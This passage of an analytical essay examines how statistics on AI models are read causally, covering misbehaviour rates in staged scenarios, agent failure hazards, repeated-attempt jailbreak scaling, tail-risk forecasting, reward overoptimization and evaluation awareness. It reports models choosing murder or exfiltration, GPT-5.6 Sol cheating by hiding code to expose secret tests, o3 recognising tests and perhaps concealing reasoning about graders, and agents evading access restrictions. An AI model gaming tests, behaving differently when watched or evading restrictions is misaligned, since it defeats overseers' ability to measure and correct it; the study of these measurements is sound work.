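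Training experiments support this reply. Qwen3-32B, an open model, chose murder or exfiltration in roughly 40% to 46% of the staged scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy trained it on nearly 10,000 answers written from a philosophical outlook that emphasises impermanence, mixed with about 3,000 of its own answers to everyday prompts. The rate dropped to about 4%. In an earlier run, they had added everyday answers only after the philosophical training, and the rate was 41%. The test was the same, so most of this difference must come from the training.

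Domingues and colleagues did more to rule out other explanations. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. On the four behaviours that a grader checks against a correct answer, training on bad answers raised the misbehaviour score by 0.261 on average, and training on good answers lowered it by 0.023. The copies shared a training procedure and a random seed, so the difference came from the content of the answers. The copies differed by only 1.5 percentage points on ability tests, though a small loss of general ability might explain part of the difference in misbehaviour.

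Such controls are necessary because almost any fine-tuning can disturb a model. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% after training the same model on insecure code would therefore not show that the insecure code caused the misalignment.

But this reply works only for the contexts in the test, because a disposition in one context may not carry over to others. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The rate also doesn't measure how firmly training has fixed a disposition. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that had learned the philosophical outlook in different ways and gave both some further, harmless training. One version lost up to 88% of its improvement and the other up to 39%. They ran this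 test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it shows that a low rate at release can rise if customers fine-tune the model.

The defensible causal claim is therefore that a particular change in training lowers p_k, the probability of misbehaviour in context k, for stated contexts. This lowers the overall rate r for any fixed mix of those contexts. Supporting the claim requires a comparison in which only the training differs.

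### Two results from system cards

Williams and colleagues compare the Challenging Prompts scores in GPT-5.4's system card with the rates in real use. For help with violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe responses on Challenging Prompts rose from 2.1% for GPT-5.2 to 2.9% for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000. The test scores could therefore mislead a reader about the direction of change in real use.

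Both results can be correct. The test uses prompts that earlier models had failed on, so it gives great weight to rare contexts. GPT-5.4 may be slightly worse in those contexts and better in the more common ones. The 2.9% score is also about 180 times the rate in real use, so it is useless for estimating how often users will get such help. A low score can mislead too. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe responses on the test, down from 7.7%, but the rate in real use was 11.4 per 100,000, only slightly below GPT-5.2's 13.2.

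The other result is OpenAI's report that, in testing before release, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories (the GPT-5.5 system card has more about these). The comparison used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with GPT-5.4 as a coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over each session at its final turn. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would have been dangerous, so another language model simulated the tools, using a copy of the code, a database of past tool responses and a record of the original session.

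Because both models started from the same sessions, a changed mix of tasks can't explain the difference. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the model than comparing rates in use before and after a release. The simulation was also realistic. Another model could hardly distinguish GPT-5.5's simulated turns from the original ones, and when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the misbehaviour rates were roughly the same as in real use.

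However, the record of the original session is most useful for simulating tools when the model being tested makes the same tool calls as before. GPT-5.5 will have made different calls more often than GPT-5.4 did when replaying its own sessions, so its simulated tools may have been less realistic. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour, so some of GPT-5.5's higher rate could come from the simulation. OpenAI could check this by applying the same graders to GPT-5.5's real sessions, as it did for GPT-5.4. But the mix of tasks will have changed by then, so it would also need to replay those new sessions with GPT-5.4.

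## Failure over long tasks and many attempts

Some forecasters put a success or failure rate into a formula as if it produced the outcomes. They treat it as a fixed chance that applies in every minute of a task, every attempt at a problem or every request from a user. They can then make forecasts for cases nobody has tested, such as a week-long task or the billionth request. These forecasts depend on the same chance applying each time.

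### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord proposed the simplest such formula for METR's time-horizon data. He assumed that each AI agent (a model working by itself with tools) has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that if it hasn't failed yet, its chance of failing in the next minute of human working time is the same throughout a task.

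If the hazard rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is S(t) = e^(−λt). At the 50% horizon h this equals one half, so λ = (ln 2)/h and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon h is then a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of 0.32h, and setting it to 0.99 gives a 99% horizon of about h/70.

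Ord suggested a mechanism that would produce this pattern. A long task may consist of many subtasks, all of which the agent has to get right, and current agents may be poor at recovering from mistakes. He called the evidence for this indirect. By contrast, *Agent Economics*, a forecast on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats a constant failure probability per step as a fact and the half-life as the only number that matters much for whether agents are economically feasible.

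Whether the mechanism is real affects how to improve the success rate. Suppose an agent completes 25% of two-hour tasks, and a supervisor starts checking its work after each hour and letting it redo a failed hour once. If failures are random slips, the checks raise the success rate for each hour from 50% to 75%, and for the whole task from 25% to 56%. If the agent instead always completes a quarter of the tasks and never completes the rest, the success rate stays at 25%.

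### Claude Opus 4.5 and falling hazards

Ord's formula fitted early models fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which under the formula implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes.

The fit is much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 50% horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes. Even the low end of METR's interval for the 50% horizon, 110 minutes, would imply 35 minutes. METR reads both horizons off one fitted curve, so an error in the curve's slope could explain part of the gap. Still, other models deviate in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter.

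A common alternative is the Weibull curve, which adds a parameter κ:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. A later reanalysis of METR's data found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all.

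The table shows what different values of κ imply for an agent with Opus 4.5's 50% horizon:

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93 minutes | 4 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical estimate) | 44 minutes | 15 seconds | 20% |
| 0.48 (matches both of METR's figures) | 27 minutes | 3 seconds | 25% |

If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower κ does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low κ, but the fit to all its results gave a value similar to those of other agents. This puzzled him, and he suspected noise in the data.

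METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. He concludes that 99% horizons, which matter for much useful work, are deeply uncertain. Forecasts built on the half-life are uncertain for the same reason. *On economics of ASI agents* redoes the calculation from *Agent Economics*, by the same author, with falling hazard rates and finds that agents would succeed at long tasks often enough to change the economics.

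### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

The fitted hazard can fall even if no agent becomes more reliable as it works, as Ord pointed out in a 2025 footnote. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and a curve fitted to all of them averages over these differences.

Suppose that half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a hazard of 1.0 per hour, and half are easy, with a hazard of 0.1 per hour. In any given minute, an agent has about a 1.7% chance of failing on a hard task and a 0.17% chance on an easy one. These chances never change, but the hazard calculated from the overall success rate does:

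hazard at t = (1.0·e^(−t) + 0.1·e^(−0.1t)) / (e^(−t) + e^(−0.1t))

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Overall success | Aggregate hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 37% | 90% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 14% | 82% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 5 hours | 1% | 61% | 31% | 0.11 |

The aggregate hazard falls because the runs still going after two hours are mostly on easy tasks, which is a composition effect. The mixture has a 50% horizon of about 108 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes, or about a quarter as long. That ratio is close to the one METR found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though every task in the mixture follows Ord's original formula.

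The human results have the same problem. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. They completed more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give 6%. This may be because people are better than AI agents at correcting their mistakes. But METR's human curve also combines people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

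*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows more generally that if the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is equally compatible with hazards that fall, stay constant or rise within each task, given a suitable mix of difficulty. For Opus 4.5, the ratio is less than a tenth. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the curve more precise, but could not distinguish between these three possibilities.

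### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the possibilities. If a task has a constant hazard z, two independent runs both succeed with probability

e^(−zt) × e^(−zt) = e^(−z·2t)

This is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally hard task of twice the length. The two chances stay equal when averaged over any mix of hazards, as long as the mix is the same at every length. In the example above, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 48% of the time, and one run of a two-hour task succeeds equally often. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the single task must be more than twice as long to match the two runs, or less than twice as long if the hazard rises.

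Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs, and none of the main analyses gave reliable evidence of falling hazards. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the matching task was typically only about 1.3 times as long, which suggests rising hazards. Runs launched together may fail for a shared reason, such as a server fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, and the result held. The result was less stable in the newer data. Nine of ten leading models showed the same pattern overall, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

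So the view that hazards fall within a task, which Ord adopted in 2026, has little support from repeated runs. The conclusion that they rise isn't secure either, because Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint and assumes that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length. A rising hazard could mean that an agent's errors build up as it works, or just that difficulty grows faster than the time humans take. METR's data can't distinguish these explanations because they don't include any task at two lengths.

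*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) took the more direct approach of varying the length of tasks while keeping the kind of task the same, using 10,664 runs. A constant chance of failure per step fitted the results best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped, and some strong models were nearly perfect until that point. How quickly success declined depended almost as much on the kind of task as on the model.

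These experiments support a per-step mechanism for the tasks they used. However, the comparison included only three shapes: constant hazard, a threshold and a straight line. It did not include a gradually falling hazard, so the experiments provide no evidence against one.

### Many attempts at one problem

Mixed difficulty also explains a scaling law for repeated attempts. In 2024 Brown and colleagues gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Hughes and colleagues did much the same with *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. In both cases, the average success rate after k attempts followed

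−log(success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b)

When the success rate is close to 1, the left side nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of k.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that this is odd. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially and so eventually much faster than any power law. They found the expected exponential decline when they checked individual problems.

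The power law comes from the spread of p across problems. Suppose p follows a Beta(b, 1) distribution, in which the share of problems with p below x is x^b. Its density is b·p^(b−1), which for b below 1 puts many problems near zero. Averaging the chance of failure over all problems gives

unsolved share = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k · b·p^(b−1) dp = Γ(b+1)·Γ(k+1)/Γ(k+b+1) ≈ Γ(b+1)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and the approximation holds for large k. The reason is simple. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/k, and their share of the total is k^(−b).

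With b = 0.3, which is within the range of 0.19 to 0.37 for the Pythia family of open models on these problems, the unsolved shares are:

| Attempts | A problem with p = 1% | A problem with p = 0.01% | The whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.9% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 22.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 90% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 5.7% |

Making ten times as many attempts halves the share of problems in the whole set that remain unsolved, but no single problem follows this pattern. The average chance that the next attempt solves a still-unsolved problem falls from 23% at the start to 0.03% after 1,000 failures, although no problem has become harder. This is the same effect as the falling hazard in the mixture of easy and hard tasks.

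Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). This explains an exception in the jailbreak data, where the curve for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, fell faster than a power law. Every prompt jailbroke the model within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard prompts.

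Users can choose the number of attempts, and raising it increases the share of problems solved, so the law can be read causally for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. But the exponent depends on the set as much as on the model. If the benchmark's designers removed every problem with p below 0.1%, the power law would eventually give way to an exponential decline, even though the model hadn't changed. Someone with one problem to solve needs to know that problem's p, which can't be read off the exponent.

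The attempts also have to be independent. A model that always picks its most likely next token will usually give the same answer each time, so 10,000 attempts are usually no more likely to succeed than one. Hughes and colleagues sampled the jailbreaks in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes "independent attempts" not quite accurate, but they expect it to make little difference to their main results.

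They also used the theory to forecast the exponent from the distribution of p instead of extending the aggregate curve. On simulated data, this cut the relative error about tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts success over as many as 1,000 attempts from 100 or fewer per problem. But a problem with a p of 1 in 10,000 will usually produce no successes in 100 attempts, just like an impossible one. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about how many problems of each kind there are.

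### No failures in a thousand tests

Safety teams face this difficulty when a test finds no failures at all. Suppose a model gives n independent responses, and each has the same chance p of being harmful. The chance of seeing no harmful response is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 1,000 clean responses, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. A service that answers 10 million requests a day could still produce 30,000 harmful replies daily. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the team would need about 3 million clean responses.

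The rule works without a theory of why models fail, but the tests have to be independent draws from the requests that people will send. A thousand rewordings of 20 requests provide much less evidence than a thousand separate requests. If the grader catches only half of the harmful responses, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a test with no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a query in the test and still answer it once in 10,000 responses. Researchers can estimate this probability by sampling many responses or, if the behaviour is producing one exact sentence, calculate it from the probabilities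 the model gives to each token in it.

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the most dangerous one in 100,000.

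In an invented example, the results might be:

| Most dangerous query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The two measured probabilities are 10^−6 and 10^−4. Because the line is straight, each further step multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, giving −2.67 and then −1.78.

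Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and checked the forecasts against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts of the highest probability of one particular harmful sentence were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method of fitting a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

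The forecasts were better in a smaller but more realistic test, which counted any response containing a key piece of the instructions. The average error there was 0.17 powers of ten. The researchers also forecast how often models with different standing instructions would choose actions such as seeking power, but they used multiple-choice questions, and the answers may be weak evidence of what a model does when it acts freely.

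All these checks covered deployments at most about 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but nobody has checked forecasts at that scale. A later study, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also forecast the worst response to unseen queries, but its simulated deployment was only 2.3 times the size of its test set.

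The forecast depends mainly on the assumptions that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the line stays straight beyond the highest score in the test. Jones and colleagues support the straight line with extreme value theory, which shows that the largest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. They assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with scaling laws for training loss.

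Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show how the forecast can fail. Suppose one prompt in 100 million belongs to a kind that reliably breaks a model's safeguards. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion will contain about 100. The line is then fitted only to the other prompts, so the forecast will be too low. Drawing the test prompts at random from real use doesn't solve this, because the dangerous kind is too rare to be likely to appear.

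They also tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They also found that further training can change the shape of a model's tail, so a line fitted to one version may not fit the next.

A company might use such a forecast to decide how widely to release a model. If the model receives half as many queries, drawn at random from the same source, the expected worst case becomes less severe. But a wider release usually also changes the mix of requests, which the forecast doesn't cover.

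### What each forecast needs

The forecasts in this section need different things to be true:

| Forecast | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Success on new tasks of the same kind, at lengths already tested | A stable mix of tasks |
| An upper limit on failures after a clean test | Independent tests and a stable mix of requests |
| Problems solved with ten times as many attempts | Independent attempts, the same problems and the right distribution of very hard ones |
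| The worst response in a much larger deployment | A stable mix of requests and a tail that keeps its shape |
| The 99% horizon, or success on much longer tasks | The right curve where there is little or no data |
| The benefit of checking an agent's work every hour | Failures that happen step by step |

A purely descriptive reading is enough to forecast success on similar tasks. METR's curve will hold for new tasks drawn in the same way, whatever makes agents fail. The rule of three needs only slightly stronger assumptions. Forecasts about more attempts or more requests also don't require an explanation of why failures happen, but they can be badly wrong if they misestimate the rarest cases.

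Only the forecast about hourly checks requires a per-step mechanism, because it predicts the effect of changing how the agent works. A good fit to the half-life formula or the Weibull curve can't establish that mechanism. A company could test the forecast by giving agents the same long tasks with and without hourly checks and comparing how many they finish.

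## What happens when people and models respond to the regularity

A statistical regularity can stop holding because people act on it. Economists ran into this problem when governments tried to exploit the relation between inflation and unemployment. The same problem arises when AI developers train a model to raise a score, or test a model that can tell it is being tested.

### Inflation and unemployment

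The Phillips curve is the observation that unemployment tends to be low when prices and wages rise quickly. Many economists of the 1960s treated it as a trade-off that governments could use, accepting more inflation in return for more jobs. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that the trade-off would disappear once a government relied on it. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

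In his model, sellers see the price of their own product but not the general price level. A seller whose price rises more than expected can't tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising. Producing more makes sense only in the first case, so sellers compromise and produce a little more. For the whole economy,

output above trend = s × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

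Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation averages 2%, so sellers expect 2%. In a year of 4% inflation, output is 1% above trend and unemployment is low. An economist with 20 years of such data would find a stable trade-off and might tell the government that 6% inflation will keep output 2% above trend. That would be right for one year, while the higher inflation is a surprise. Once sellers expect 6%, output returns to trend and inflation stays at 6%.

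The slope s can change too. It is proportional to the share of an unexpected price rise that sellers attribute to their own market. That share is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of price differences between markets and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level. If the two variances are equal, the share is a half. If an erratic government then triples σ², the share falls to a quarter, and the same surprise raises output half as much as before.

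Lucas accepted that economists' models forecast the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them in response to recent errors. He denied that this success was evidence of what would happen under a different policy. Errors in predicting a policy's effects could be large. By his calculation, an investment tax credit that firms expect to be temporary could have about 4.5 times the effect of one they expect to be permanent.

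Historical evidence partly supports Lucas. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. They found that wage equations shifted considerably when inflation began to behave differently, especially when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods currency system collapsed in the late 1960s. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the Federal Reserve's October 1979 policy change, which aimed to bring inflation down, had little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982. So a relation that people can respond to does not necessarily break immediately.

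### Goodhart and Campbell

Two other warnings from the 1970s sound similar. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when the authorities used them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more officials rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it. For instance, if a school's funding depends on exam results, teachers may drill pupils for the exam and neglect everything else.

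In Lucas's example, the inflation and unemployment figures stay accurate. Sellers come to expect higher prices but have no wish to influence the figures, whereas Campbell's teachers have a reason to raise the test score itself. Goodhart's warning is broader, because a measure can fail as a target even if nobody reacts to it.

### Training against a score

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a developer optimizes too strongly for this predicted score. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, selected responses that the proxies scored highly, and then scored those responses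 with the gold model.

In the simplest method, *best-of-n*, a chatbot writes n responses and the proxy picks its favourite. The proxy score kept rising with n, but the gold score rose and then fell, following

R = d(α − β·d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d measures how far the selected responses have moved from the chatbot's ordinary ones. The constant α sets the early gain and β how quickly it turns into a loss. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

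| Responses to choose from (n) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer who saw only the first row and assumed the gain would stay proportional to d would expect 2.2 in the last row.

Regression to the mean accounts for part of the shortfall, since some responses score highly on the proxy partly by luck. But if the proxy score were the sum of the gold score and random noise, each following a bell curve, the gold score would still rise whenever the proxy score did. Because the gold score instead falls, Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise doesn't follow a bell curve or that there is another cause, such as the proxy misjudging unusual responses.

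Nobody adapts in this experiment, and both reward models stay fixed. The proxy still scores ordinary responses as accurately as before, but its scores stop tracking the other model's because selection favours responses that the proxy never scored reliably. A safety team that retrains a chatbot until it passes one grader runs the same risk. The misbehaviour rates from that grader may have tracked harm well before retraining, but the rate afterwards partly reflects responses that the grader misjudges.

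Yet the failure followed a predictable curve. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. A similar formula, with a logarithm in place of the second d, fitted the results from reinforcement learning. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), this second formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

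A more recent study asks how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the optimisation budget (d² in Gao's notation), M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p describes how far comparisons carry over between prompts. Beyond a certain K, the data can support no further gain, so a developer should increase K only about as fast as the logarithm of M.

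Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the best gain followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. A straight line in ln M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so that experiment shows steeply diminishing returns from extra data but doesn't establish the exact formula. Results for the larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. The researchers used best-of-n and a related way of reweighting responses, and they still need to repeat the test with human judges and full training.

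### Models that recognise tests

A language model can also respond to being measured, which is closer to Lucas's problem. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that it rose during the training of OpenAI's o3. The share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was in one went from 2% to 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, adds that this happened before any safety training, in a phase that rewarded the model only for capability.

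Such a rise could affect a forecast. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the conversations it classifies as ordinary use and in 1% of those it classifies as tests, and never classifies ordinary use as a test.

| Share of tests it recognises | Rate in tests | Rate in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 20.6% | 4.2% | 5% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 5% |

A forecaster who extended the middle column would predict that users will soon see far less misbehaviour, though nothing has changed for them.

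The example assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Experimental evidence suggests that awareness can affect behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that a model's rate of covert actions changed when researchers inserted or deleted remarks about testing in its written reasoning. The same paper cites a finding that models which mention testing often behave more safely. That correlation is weaker evidence, since newer models may be both more aware and better trained.

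But awareness of being tested doesn't always lower the measured rate. In one of the o3 tests, the model had to show a safety board its earlier private answers about the powers it wanted. As training went on, it reasoned more about hidden checks, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. This can happen when a model recognises a test but guesses wrongly what the test rewards.

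Falling rates are also hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at a late stage of capability training to 0.7% in the released o3. Reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to act honestly or only learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the graders.

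A model's writing therefore gives only a lower limit on its awareness, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also points out. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) instead asked 12 models directly whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best. This measurement is confounded too, because all the judges found Claude's real conversations more natural than those of other models, so the score depends partly on which models' conversations the researchers collect.

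More realistic tests reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that a test whose task itself makes a model suspicious is still a fair guide if users set the same kinds of task, because the model will be equally suspicious in use. Williams and colleagues found that rates of test awareness in OpenAI's simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

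### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal one task's secret tests, and on another task it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

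The table gives METR's estimates under three scoring rules. The last column shows when models would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours) if horizons kept doubling every 89 days from each estimate.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | June 2027 |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | October 2026 |
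| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the choice of scoring rule makes a bigger difference than a year of progress.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This probably understates what GPT-5.6 could do, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and excluding them removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

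It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to interpret a doubtful measurement, but a forecaster can't then use the resulting judgment as independent evidence that the trend has continued.

METR also found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies. If future models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the drop could mean that they had learned to avoid detection, not that they were behaving better.

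### When people believe the curve

People also respond to published regularities. Moore's law began in 1965 as an observation by the engineer Gordon Moore. From the 1990s, the semiconductor industry published roadmaps with dates for each new generation of chips, so that chipmakers and their equipment suppliers could plan together. A company that expects its rivals to keep to the schedule has a reason to keep to it too.

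The roadmaps are good evidence that companies planned around the trend, but not that the trend would have been slower without roadmaps. The doubling began decades earlier, and growing demand for computers could have paid for the same research. We also have no chip industry without a target to use as a comparison. Belief in the trend was not enough to sustain it, since progress slowed in the 2010s although everyone in the industry knew Moore's law.

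Even if the target did speed up progress, the companies were acting on their belief in the curve. A forged chart would have had the same effect if they had believed it, while a true pattern that nobody had noticed would have had none. Past chips did influence later investment, because Moore would never have published a line if they had not followed one. But a causal reading of the curve would mean that the date itself raises the number of transistors on a chip, which it does not.

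Something similar to the forged chart has happened in AI. DeepMind made Gopher too large for the amount of text it was trained on, much as Kaplan's mistaken rule recommended. The rule could influence the design even though it was wrong, but DeepMind may also have been following the example of GPT-3.

Companies also cite scaling laws to justify spending on data centres. The evidence that the laws influence this spending is weaker, because an executive may cite one to support a decision made for other reasons, such as rising sales or fear of a competitor. To isolate a law's effect, an investigator would need to find cases where spending plans changed after the law was revised and other conditions stayed the same.

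If belief in scaling does sustain the spending, it also helps sustain trends over calendar time. METR's horizons grow partly because companies keep buying more compute, and they may buy it because they expect the horizons to grow. Such a trend could slow if investors lost confidence, even if extra compute still improved models as much as before. The loss formula is different because confidence can lead companies to train a larger model, but it doesn't change the loss of a model with a given size, text and training recipe.

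### When a number stops a release

People can also act on a measurement to prevent the outcome it points to. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The timing and the reported reason both support the simplest explanation, that the test results changed the decision.

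Other events may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to stop the release. Shortly before, the company had paused some work with its most capable models after an agent in training evaded restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. It was also facing a Senate investigation over an earlier attack by its agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Without these events, the same test results might not have stopped a release. The evidence that the results affected the decision would be stronger if OpenAI had written down a threshold before the tests, or if records showed that it released similar models that passed.

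Whether a bad forecast stops a release depends on the rule people apply to it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) forecast that prohibited sexual content would rise by about 40% compared with GPT-5.5, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. OpenAI judged that rate low enough and went ahead with the release.

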